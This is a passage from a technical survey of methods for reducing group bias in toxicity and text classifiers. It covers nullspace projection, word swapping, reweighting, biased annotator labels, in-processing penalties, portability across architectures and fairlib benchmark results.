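A new linear classifier can usually still predict the group from what remains by using a different weighted sum. The method therefore repeats the two steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing. For BERT, whose representations have 768 numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds. The original final layer may no longer work well after so many changes, so they train a new one on the edited representations. Unlike methods that use only the scores, this method requires access to the model's internal representations.

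Equalized odds compares texts with the same label, and group information can remain among these even when it is gone from the data as a whole. So in each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the linear classifier only on texts from one randomly chosen class, such as the biographies of nurses. They tested the method on Bias in Bios with three ways of turning a biography into numbers.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
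|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Sum of word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

The gap, again measured as the root mean square over all occupations in percentage points, fell by roughly 40% to 50%. Accuracy fell by more than five points with word vectors and with BERT, but rose slightly with word counts.

Correcting the decisions reduced accuracy more when the group was a strong clue to the label. On tweets in which dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the gap between the dialects fell from 19 to 16 points and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, the gap fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%. The uncorrected model was more accurate with the skewed data, which suggests that the test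 tweets were skewed too. If so, much of the lost accuracy had come from using dialect as a clue.

The method removes only what a linear classifier can find. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The remaining information matters less if the new final layer is linear, but a more complex classifier may bring the bias back.

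Later work tries to remove information about the group more thoroughly or with less damage to the representations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the relations between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and edits each representation using the network's gradients, so it can also remove information that no single weighted sum captures.

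## Why do data-based methods depend so heavily on the text and its group labels?

Pre-processing changes the data the model learns from. A program that swaps identity terms has to find those terms and replace them with words that fit. Reweighting and resampling leave the wording alone, but the developer has to know the group of each text. Both approaches also normally keep the human toxicity labels, including incorrect ones. Post-processing acts on scores or representations, so it works in much the same way whatever the language or wording of the texts.

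### Words without a counterpart

Swapping places other groups in the same sentence and keeps the label. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* spells out what this assumes about an ideal, unbiased collection of texts. With z for the identity terms, x⁻ for the rest of the text and y for the label, the assumptions are:

Q(x⁻ | z) = Q(x⁻)

Q(y | x⁻, z) = Q(y | x⁻)

The first assumption is that people write the same things about every group. The second is that the label depends only on the rest of the text. Changing "She gives birth" to "He gives birth" violates the first assumption. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives another example, "he has hot flashes because of menopause". The insult "That's so gay" violates the second assumption, because replacing "gay" with a term for another group changes the correct label.

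A few absurd sentences probably do little harm to a toxicity classifier, since "harmless" is still the right label for them. But failed swaps are common in real text. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested swapping on a mixture of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. They compared plain swapping with a stricter version that skipped sentences with political or historical keywords, usually let a language model choose the replacement, and had a language model check the result for grammar and facts. One person then judged samples of 100 sentences.

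| | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, plain swapping | 40% | 23% | 6% |
| Correct decisions, stricter version | 77% | 78% | 46% |
| Sentences changed, plain swapping | 190,000 | 18,000 | 6,100 |
| Sentences changed, stricter version | 80,000 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Reduction in group imbalance, plain swapping | 44% | 85% | 47% |
| Reduction in group imbalance, stricter version | 63% | 6% | 7% |

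Leaving a sentence unchanged also counts as correct if no good swap exists. One failed swap changed what a speaker missed from "the fans, especially the kids" to "the over-70s". In another, the stricter version turned a Lutheran credit union into a Jewish one, although "Lutheran" was part of the institution's name.

Gender is easier because pronouns reveal it even in sentences that have nothing to do with gender. Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to what they are saying, so the rest of the sentence tends to fit only the original group. The stricter version therefore rejected nearly every age or religion swap and left the data almost as unbalanced as before.

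Finding the terms is also difficult. Görge and colleagues had a language model propose words for each group and then checked them by hand. They kept 142 pairs for gender but only 19 words for middle age, because words such as "parent" fit people of many ages. They removed "monk" from the Buddhist list because it was ambiguous. Klu and Sethi point out that "black" can be a colour or a race. They tried counting such words only when used to describe a person, but this missed so many real mentions of a group that the labels became less accurate overall.

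### Swapping in other languages

English marks gender mainly in pronouns and a limited set of nouns. In many other languages, articles, adjectives or verbs have to agree with the noun. To change the engineer's gender in the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled), a program has to change four words, producing "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". If it changes only the noun, the sentence is ungrammatical and the other three words still show the old gender. In Hebrew, verbs change as well.

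Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that works in four steps. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and writes their new forms. For the third step it looks for the most probable set of grammatical tags m, such as "masculine singular":

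P(m) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words. The factor ψ is high if the tags of two linked words agree, as those of an adjective and its noun should. The factor φ is higher if a tag stays as it was, so that the program changes no more than necessary.

Native speakers had rewritten 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences for comparison. The program found 74% of the necessary tag changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. Of the changes it made, 93% were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. If its misses were independent, it would find every change in a Spanish sentence that needed three about 40% of the time. It did especially poorly on phrases such as "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), because it did not identify both nouns as referring to the same person.

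Even so, adding the rewritten sentences to the training data reduced gender stereotyping in language models for four languages by a factor of 2.5 on average. So imperfect swaps can be useful, but each language needs its own grammatical resources, which Zmigrod and colleagues took from existing annotated collections.

### Groups that no word names

Swapping group terms fails when the bias concerns the author's group and the text doesn't mention that group. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, give the example of a message from someone looking forward to seeing a friend's new home, which ends "Yup, I goin to be a great guest!" Their classifier called this message negative, but recognized it as positive when "Yes" and "going" replaced "Yup" and "goin", neither of which names a group.

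To see how such errors arise, they trained small networks on tweets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers from two groups of authors, but made 80% of one group's examples positive and only 20% of the other's. When white authors were the mostly happy group, the classifier missed 21% of their happy tweets and 63% of Black authors' happy tweets. The same pattern appeared with age. Networks trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user had a false positive rate of 25% for authors aged 18 to 34 and 10% for older ones. Style and choice of topic can reveal an author's age even when the text contains no words that a program could usefully swap.

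Much of a dialect is grammar, so a developer who wants a Standard American English version of a tweet in dialect has to translate the whole tweet, not just replace the dialect words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, which tended to continue African American English text in Standard American English. Grammatical features triggered this most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Translation can easily change a tweet's tone, which may be what makes it offensive or harmless.

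### How crossed groups shrink

Balancing avoids these problems of wording, but it needs enough texts in every combination of group and class. One reason to group authors by race and gender together is that a classifier can treat races equally and genders equally but still be biased against some combinations of the two. Suppose its false positive rate is 5% for white men and Black women and 15% for Black men and white women, and each of these four groups wrote the same number of harmless texts. The rate is then 10% for men, women, white authors and Black authors, so a developer who checked gender and race separately would miss the bias.

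A dataset with two classes and k yes-or-no attributes has 2^(k+1) combinations to balance. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) used 23,000 training tweets labelled for hate speech and for the author's gender, age, race and location. The average combination has 5,750 tweets with one attribute, but about 720 with all four, because there are then 32 combinations. Subramanian and colleagues had also excluded every tweet missing any of the four group labels.

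Some combinations of attributes have far fewer examples than the average. In another experiment, Subramanian and colleagues trained classifiers on 13,000 biographies of nurses and surgeons. Only 13% of the nurses were men, and 2.5% worked in countries outside the wealthy group. If half the biographies are of nurses, and gender and country are unrelated, about 21 of the 13,000 describe male nurses in poorer countries. Down-sampling all eight combinations of occupation, gender and country group to that size would leave 168 biographies. Reweighting would keep them all, but each of those 21 would count about 77 times as much as in the original data, so a few unusual biographies could shape what the model learns about the whole group.

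The same scarcity affects methods that act during training. Subramanian and colleagues trained a model under the constraint that each group's true positive rate stay close to the overall rate. They used validation data to select versions that lost no more than 5% of performance. On the hate speech test data, the largest gap between a group's rate and the overall rate was 34 percentage points without a correction, 23 when they constrained each attribute separately, and 14 when they constrained all 80 single and crossed groups. On the biographies, the largest gap was 13 points with separate constraints and 17 with single and crossed groups. Crossing the groups therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer model, perhaps because the rates for very small groups are too uncertain to guide training.

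### What wrong group labels do to the weights

Programs often assign the group labels. On Civil Comments, the best programs that Klu and Sethi tested reached an F1 score of 91% to 92%, which combines the share of real mentions that a program finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

The invented example, in which 1,000 of 10,000 comments contain an identity term, shows the effect that errors of this size can have. If a program misses 8% of these comments and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,000, its F1 score is about 92%. The developer calculates weights from the program's labels, but the table shows the resulting toxicity rates for the true groups.

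| Group labels behind the weights | Toxic share, identity term | Toxic share, no identity term |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 50% | 10% |
| Correct labels | 14% | 14% |
| Errors unrelated to toxicity | 20% | 13% |
| As many errors, but all missed comments are toxic | 24% | 13% |

When the program that detects identity terms makes errors unrelated to toxicity, about a sixth of the original 40-point difference remains. When it misses identity terms only in toxic comments, which could happen if abusive writers misspell them to get past filters, more than a quarter remains. The missed comments then receive the weight for toxic comments without an identity term, about 1.3, when the correct weight is 0.28.

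Group labels are less reliable for rare groups, because an error rate that is low for the whole dataset can still put more wrong comments than right ones in a small group. If only 100 of the 10,000 comments are about a group, the same program finds 92 of them and wrongly adds 99 others. Suppose half of the 100 are toxic. Only about 31% of the comments that the program assigns to the group are toxic, so the weight for toxic comments comes out at 0.45 instead of 0.28.

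Dialect is an even less reliable guide if the developer cares about race. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of only 0.21 between the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English and the author's self-reported race. Many African Americans use the dialect in only some of their tweets or not at all, so balancing by dialect can leave much of the imbalance between Black and white authors in place.

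### Why balancing cannot repair biased class labels

Even perfect group labels do not help if annotators wrongly marked harmless texts as toxic. Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" in two widely used datasets, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. A classifier trained on the first dataset flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

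These correlations could reflect differences in how the researchers had collected the tweets, so Sap and colleagues also tested the annotators. They asked separate groups of workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the text, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

| What workers saw or considered | African American English tweets rated offensive to anyone | Rated offensive to the worker |
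|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same, so the difference comes from the workers' judgments. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more mildly to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the difference doesn't show which judgments were right. Labels can rate text as too toxic or not toxic enough. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

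Weights cannot correct wrong labels, because a weight depends only on the group and the label, so it is the same whether the label is right or wrong. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 tweets in a dialect are really toxic, and that annotators mark these and 260 harmless ones as toxic. The group's toxic share is then 40%. To lower it to the true 14%, balancing gives each tweet with a toxic label a weight of 0.35. The 140 toxic tweets now count as 49, and the 260 harmless ones as 91, so 65% of what the model learns to treat as toxic in this dialect is still harmless. Down-sampling at random has the same problem, and swapping copies the wrong label along with the text.

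Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried filtering and relabelling on 86,000 tweets. Their filters needed no group labels. One filter, DataMaps, sorts examples by how confidently and consistently a model predicts their labels during training. Zhou and colleagues kept either the hardest, the most ambiguous or the easiest third of the data, on the theory that easy examples contain the most superficial clues.

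For relabelling, the researchers used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

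They then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on each version. The correlation in the table is between toxic labels in the training data and the estimated probability that the text is in African American English.

| Training data | Correlation | Harmless dialect tweets flagged | Flagging rate of Black authors relative to white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 16.8% | 1.74 |
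| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Easiest third | 0.53 | 19.5% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7% | 1.53 |

The hardest third of examples had the weakest association between dialect and toxicity, but relabelling reduced false flags more than filtering for those examples did. On a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race, filtering increased the ratio between the rates at which Black and white users' tweets were flagged. Relabelling gave an F1 score of 91.6% for toxic tweets, compared with 92.3% for the original data.

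The comparison somewhat favours relabelling, because it changed labels in only one direction and only for one dialect. A model trained on the new labels would flag tweets in that dialect less often even if some of the changes were wrong. The test labels also came from the original annotators, so the false positive rate leaves out harmless tweets that they had marked as toxic. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 translations in practice and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators, which costs more but corrects the judgments behind the labels.

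### Do only data-based methods need labels?

People often claim that dependence on group labels is a weakness of pre-processing, and that a developer can avoid it by changing the training algorithm or the decisions instead. The next table compares what the methods need besides the usual class labels.

| Method | Identity terms | Group labels in training or validation | Group label of each new text | Access to the model |
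|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | Yes, with counterparts | No | No | Retraining |
| Adding harmless texts | Yes, to find suitable texts | No | No | Retraining |
| Reweighting, resampling | Only if they supply the group labels | Yes | No | Retraining |
| Filtering by difficulty | No | No | No | Retraining |
| Distribution matching, adversarial training, loss equalization, worst-group training | No | Yes | No | Training code |
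| Counterfactual logit pairing | Yes, with counterparts | No | No | Training code |
| Explanation penalty | Yes, or a program that finds words | No | No | Training code |
| Group thresholds | No | Yes, in validation | Yes | Scores |
| Learned correction | No | Yes, for some texts | No | Outputs and input texts |
| Nullspace projection | No | Yes | No | Internal representations |

Most in-processing methods, which change the training, also need group labels. Liu and colleagues chose this approach because collecting texts from more groups of authors is expensive and swapping was impossible. But their method trains a second network to predict the author's race, age or gender, so it still needs labels for these attributes. If the labels are wrong, the main model learns to hide the wrong distinction. Some in-processing methods need group labels for only part of the data, which lowers the cost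 of labelling.

Methods that edit texts differ from the rest mainly in their dependence on wording. They need no separate group labels, because the identity terms serve that purpose, but they fail if the terms are ambiguous, have no counterpart or do not occur. Counterfactual logit pairing is an in-processing method, but it has the same weakness because it compares each text with a copy in which the identity terms are swapped. A developer can start with a word list if the bias is against groups that English texts name directly, but most of the available methods for dialect bias require knowing something about who wrote the texts.

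### Does cleaning the data clean the model?

Görge and colleagues tested whether a less biased dataset produces a less biased model. They removed strongly stereotyped sentences from their collection. Because 72% of its gendered terms were male, they also replaced male terms with female ones, and the stricter kind of swapping lowered this share to 58%. They then fine-tuned three language models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the cleaned text. They also fine-tuned models on the original text, which most earlier experiments had not done.

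One test uses stereotyping comments from Reddit and measures whether they are more predictable to a model when they are about a disadvantaged group than when they are about the majority. A negative score means that they are, and zero means no difference. The score of the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from −4.75 to −1.55 after fine-tuning on the cleaned text, but it improved to −1.16 after fine-tuning on the original text. The improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, and cleaning added nothing. Cleaning had inconsistent effects across the models and tests.

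A simpler test did show an effect. Görge and colleagues had the models complete sentences such as "The engineer is a" and "The nurse is a", with ten occupations stereotyped as male and ten as female. Their scores for Llama 3.1 8B correspond to these shares of gendered terms:

| Model | Male terms for "male" occupations | Female terms for "female" occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79% | 71% |
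| Fine-tuned on the original text | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on the cleaned text | 53% | 74% |

Fine-tuning on the cleaned text nearly removed the model's male stereotype but strengthened its female one. This fits how the researchers changed the data. Replacing men with women added female engineers to the text, but it also added female nurses. The model had already learned to associate nursing with women from far more text than the 18.7 million tokens used for fine-tuning. Also replacing women with men would have added male nurses.

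These models generate text and learned from it without class labels, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how far cleaning helps a toxicity classifier, which learns what counts as toxic from the data that the developer cleans. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a toxicity classifier. In the easiest third of their tweets, harmless identity terms were more strongly associated with toxicity than in the original data. Yet a classifier trained on that third wrongly flagged only 5.9% of harmless tweets with such terms, compared with 10.2% for one trained on the original data. A developer therefore cannot judge a correction by the balance of the dataset alone, and has to compare the errors of models trained on the corrected and original data.

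## Do methods carry over from one model architecture to another?

Developers often replace their models, so it matters whether a correction for bias still works when the architecture changes. A model's architecture is the parts it has and how they connect. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, in which the representation of each word depends on the whole text. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are decoders, which process text from left to right and were built to continue it. A random forest has no layers or representations.

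Surveys only partly support the argument that in-processing has the advantage of being "architecture-agnostic" because adding a penalty to the loss does not change the network's design. In *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) describe some in-processing methods as model-agnostic and others as designed for one kind of model, such as decision trees. They call pre-processing model-agnostic by definition, and most post-processing model-agnostic too. Ţifrea and colleagues list dependence on a model family among the weaknesses of in-processing.

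Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agnostic". It can mean that a developer can apply a method to any model, or that the method works equally well on all of them. Even in the weaker sense, only some in-processing methods are agnostic.

### What each method touches

| What the method uses or changes | Examples | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Word swapping, resampling | Any model the developer can train |
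| Final scores | Group thresholds, Fair Score Transformer | Any model that outputs scores |
| Loss computed from the scores | MinDiff, loss equalization, counterfactual logit pairing | Models trained with gradients |
| Representation | Adversarial training, nullspace projection | Neural networks with accessible internals |
| Particular parts | Attention penalties, adapters, updates to selected layers | Networks that have these parts or can be given them |

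MinDiff works on a small network or a large language model, but not directly on a random forest, because its penalty needs gradients. Ţifrea and colleagues' learned correction instead applies the penalty to the finished forest's scores. On four tabular datasets, it reduced violations of equalized odds by 32% to 53% compared with a strong earlier post-processing method, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%.

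Methods that act on the representation are also fairly portable. *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit with 14 correction methods. To add a new encoder, a developer writes three functions: one to set up the model, one to compute its output and one to return its representation. The methods then work with the new encoder because they attach to a standard classifier placed on top of it.

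The developer still has to take the representation from the right place. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a similar toolkit, whose BERT examples take the representation from the first position in the text. That position draws on every word in an encoder, but in a decoder it contains no information about the words that follow. An adversary attached there could hardly ever identify the group, so the correction would appear to have worked even though it had changed nothing. Developers usually use the last position for a decoder.

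Methods that change particular parts of a model are the least portable. One of them encourages the model to spread its attention over the context, which should make it rely less on a single identity term. Attention weights determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words, and they sum to 1. The method rewards high entropy, −Σ a log a, where a runs over the weights. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17.

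Decoders also use attention, but each word can attend only to itself and the words before it. The third word's attention entropy therefore cannot exceed log 3, however long the text is. The same code may run on both kinds of model, but the penalty constrains them differently.

Adapters are small networks that a developer inserts into each layer of a language model. An adapter compresses the layer's output h to fewer numbers and expands it again:

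adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

D is the compression matrix, U is the expansion matrix, g is a simple nonlinear function, and r is a copy of earlier values that bypasses the adapter. Training on swapped texts changes only the adapters. A developer can add them to most language models, but has to decide where they go in each design. Another method freezes most of the model and updates only the layers that the developer picks by name. The toolkit's example uses BERT's layer names, and the corresponding parts of GPT-2 have different names.

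A developer can feed the same edited or rebalanced texts to any model, and group thresholds need only the model's scores, so both approaches are at least as portable as an in-processing method such as a loss penalty. The advantage of most in-processing methods is instead that they do not depend on how a text is worded.

### Why a method can stop working on a larger model

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested MinDiff on networks of different sizes. They used photographs of birds, grouped by background, and photographs of celebrities, grouped by gender. For the birds, they varied the width of one layer from 10 to 10,000 numbers. At widths of about 400 or more, the network could fit every training image.

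MinDiff narrowed the gap between groups in the smaller networks but did almost nothing in the larger ones, even at the highest λ tested. A network that classifies every training example correctly and confidently has no gap on the training data. In toxicity detection, all harmless training comments would score close to 0, whatever group they mention, so MinDiff's penalty would vanish even though the gap could still be large on new comments. Worst-group training fails for a similar reason when it runs too long.

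Veldanda and colleagues restored the effect by keeping the network from fitting its training data too closely. Stopping early helped, as did penalizing large weights. A third remedy, called flooding, replaces the classification loss L with

L′ = |L − b| + b

where b is a small number such as 0.05. If L falls to 0.02, L′ is 0.08, and training pushes L back up towards 0.05. The training examples therefore never fit perfectly, and the penalty keeps something to work on. With suitable remedies, the large networks became fairer than the small ones.

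These were image classifiers. MinDiff has since narrowed gaps on Civil Comments in a classifier built on PaLM 2, so a model's size alone does not stop MinDiff from working. But language models can also fit their training texts almost perfectly. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on Civil Comments until its average loss was about 0.001.

LaBonte and colleagues' experiment shows that rebalancing is open to the same problem. Harmless comments outnumbered toxic ones by almost eight to one, so they balanced the classes, not the groups, by drawing toxic comments more often or giving them more weight. As training went on, accuracy on the worst-served group fell until it was no better than without balancing. They suspect that BERT memorized the few comments in the smallest group, which were repeated many times in training. Stopping training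 early, at the right point, seemed to prevent the collapse, as did discarding some harmless comments and then drawing toxic ones more often. This combination did better than either step alone.

In their image and text experiments, larger pretrained models generally served the worst group better, but only when a suitable method was used to balance the classes. A newer architecture may not help by itself either. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 methods, compared five language models on text and found that the basic version of BERT was competitive.

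### The same methods on encoders and decoders

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied hate speech detection with two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and three decoders, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the encoders on 6,300 to 8,000 comments for each kind of bias (race, gender and religion), but only prompted the decoders. Their explanation-based correction requires training, so they tested it only on the encoders.

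They first applied six existing methods to both encoders. The table shows the results for race on Civil Comments. "Change after swap" is the average change in the probability the model assigns to its prediction when a program swaps the group named in a comment. The other measure is the difference in the share of toxic comments missed between those about Black people and those about white people. Both are in percentage points.

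| Method | BERT, change after swap | RoBERTa, change after swap | BERT, gap in missed toxic comments | RoBERTa, gap in missed toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.2 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| Groups balanced | 3.8 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Groups and classes balanced | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
| More dropout (random switching-off of parts in training) | 3.4 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
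| Attention penalty | 3.0 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Causal debiasing | 3.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 11.3 |

Adding swapped copies made both models much less sensitive to swaps for every kind of bias on both datasets. It also widened the gap in missed toxic comments, especially for BERT. The attention penalty made BERT slightly less sensitive to swaps and RoBERTa more so.

Balancing, dropout and the attention penalty all narrowed RoBERTa's gap in missed toxic comments but slightly widened BERT's, so a developer who tested only RoBERTa might conclude that they work. With these methods, both models had gaps of about 10 to 13 points, whereas the uncorrected models' gaps were further apart. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from RoBERTa's larger initial gap, which could be partly chance because bias can vary considerably with the random seed.

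The explanation-based method adds a penalty for the importance of identity terms:

total loss = classification loss + α × average importance of the identity terms

Unlike the method of Cai and colleagues, this method uses a fixed word list and does not concentrate on texts the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the importance of terms in several ways, for instance with attention weights, with gradients or by masking the terms. They tried values of α mostly between 0.01 and 100, chose the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation data, and averaged the results of three runs.

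The correction narrowed the gap in missed toxic comments for all three kinds of bias, in both encoders and on a second dataset. Its effects on other measures varied more. With integrated gradients, which add up a word's influence as the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real one, BERT's racial gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to minimize that gap. A website that mainly wants to avoid removing harmless comments would not have benefited from this correction.

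For gender, penalizing only the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" worked about as well as using a longer list of 222 words for each gender.

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal biased predictions in decoders. They correlated the importance of identity terms with the change in the prediction when those terms were swapped. For race, the correlation was 0.62 in BERT and 0.14 in Qwen3-4B when they measured importance by attention, 0.62 and 0.27 by masking, and 0.50 and 0.32 by gradient size. Penalizing attention to identity terms was among the best corrections for BERT, but it would probably reduce bias less in Qwen3-4B because attention is such a weak indicator of bias there.

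It would also take a lot of memory. Computing gradient explanations took 0.6 gigabytes with BERT and 19.6 with Qwen3-4B. Integrated gradients took 7.0 gigabytes with BERT and 101.7 with Qwen3-4B, and training with a penalty on them takes more.

Prompts do not carry over reliably either, even between two sizes of one model. Wang and colleagues prompted the decoders to imagine a world without racial bias. With that prompt, the average change after a swap fell from 3.3 to 2.5 points in Qwen3-8B but rose from 2.6 to 3.0 in Qwen3-4B.

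### What to redo for a new model

A developer who switches models can usually keep the group labels, word lists, edited texts and much of the code, but has to refit anything that was fitted to the old model. Nullspace projection, for example, removes specific directions from the old model's representation, and the same directions encode different information in a new model's representation.

The best threshold depends on how a model distributes its scores. In the invented example, 5% of harmless comments with an identity term score above 0.8. If a new model scores 9% of them above 0.8, keeping that threshold nearly doubles their false positive rate. Refitting the thresholds takes little time. Veldanda and colleagues try pairs of group thresholds on validation data and keep the most accurate pair for which the gap between the groups stays within a set limit.

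The strength of a penalty takes longer to adjust, because each value of λ requires another training run. The fairlib toolkit offers a rule for choosing between the results, the distance to the optimum:

distance = √[ (A\* − A)² + (F\* − F)² ]

A is a candidate model's accuracy and F is its fairness, for instance 1 minus the gap. A\* and F\* are the best values achievable on the dataset, usually by different models. If A\* is 0.90 and F\* is 0.96, a model with an accuracy of 0.89 and a fairness of 0.90 has a distance of 0.061, while one with an accuracy of 0.86 and a fairness of 0.95 has a distance of 0.041. The rule therefore selects the second model, which is less accurate but fairer.

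The learned correction of Ţifrea and colleagues reduces some of this work. A developer who wants a different λ or another definition of fairness retrains only the small added term. One of their main comparisons covered three definitions using only two base models, one for each dataset. A new base model still needs a new correction, however, because the old one compensates for errors that the new model may not make.

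Finally, the developer has to measure the gaps again on the finished classifier. Görge and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a language model on swapped texts often hid its bias instead of removing it, and had little effect once the model was fine-tuned for a particular task. Explanations can't replace this measurement, since using them to rank models by sensitivity to swaps was less reliable in Wang and colleagues' study than testing the models directly on validation comments.

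Gaps between groups were harder to predict. Neither explanations nor gaps measured on validation data predicted how the models would rank by test gap better than chance. The validation sets contained only 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion, and each error rate is calculated from only the toxic comments or only the harmless ones. A developer choosing between models by their group gaps would need a much larger set.

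## Which approach does best in direct comparisons?

No approach has done best on every dataset. In the 2022 fairlib benchmark, several in-processing methods did slightly better than the others on tweets, while balancing the training data did best on biographies. In an experiment with 11,000 models, group thresholds matched or beat every other method on tables of personal data. These rankings depend heavily on the test data, how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method, and how they weighed accuracy against fairness.

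### Comparing two numbers at once

Most correction methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as λ for a loss penalty or the number of rounds for nullspace projection. Each setting produces an accuracy score and a fairness score, where fairness is usually 100 minus the gap between groups in percentage points. Plotting accuracy against fairness for many settings gives a trade-off curve.

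Suppose model A has an accuracy of 80 and a fairness of 85, B has 78 and 92, and C has 77 and 90. B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, and together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one measure without a loss on the other. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether seven points of fairness are worth two points of accuracy.

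The same problem arises with whole curves, because they often cross. In one example from Shen and colleagues, who built fairlib, nullspace projection reaches a fairness of about 95 on biographies when accuracy must be at least 70%, while their contrastive method reaches 89. When fairness must be at least 96, the contrastive method is more accurate, at 53% against 49%.

The benchmark ranks models by their distance to an ideal point, as fairlib does when choosing between settings. The ideal point in the benchmark is 100 for both accuracy and fairness. The uncorrected model for the Moji tweets has an accuracy of 72.30 and a fairness of 61.19, so its distance is √(27.70² + 38.81²) = 47.68. Balancing the training data raises the scores to 75.39 and 87.75, which reduces the distance to √(24.61² + 12.25²) = 27.49.

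The formula uses both measures in the same way, but because it squares their distances from 100, the measure further from 100 gets more weight. For the balanced model, one more point of accuracy shortens the overall distance by about 0.9, and one more point of fairness by only about 0.45. A developer who cares more about fairness would need a different formula.

### The fairlib benchmark

Shen and colleagues used small classifiers to compare eight corrections on Moji and Bias in Bios. The figures are averages over five runs, except for nullspace projection, which they ran once.

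| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji distance | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.3 | 61.2 | 47.7 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Balancing | 75.4 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 20.5 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 26.3 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 20.4 |
| Diverse adversaries that also see the class label | 75.0 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 81.9 | 89.0 | 21.2 |
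| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 20.6 |
| Contrastive method | 75.7 | 87.8 | 27.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 23.9 |
| Loss equalization | 75.3 | 89.2 | 27.0 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 21.4 |
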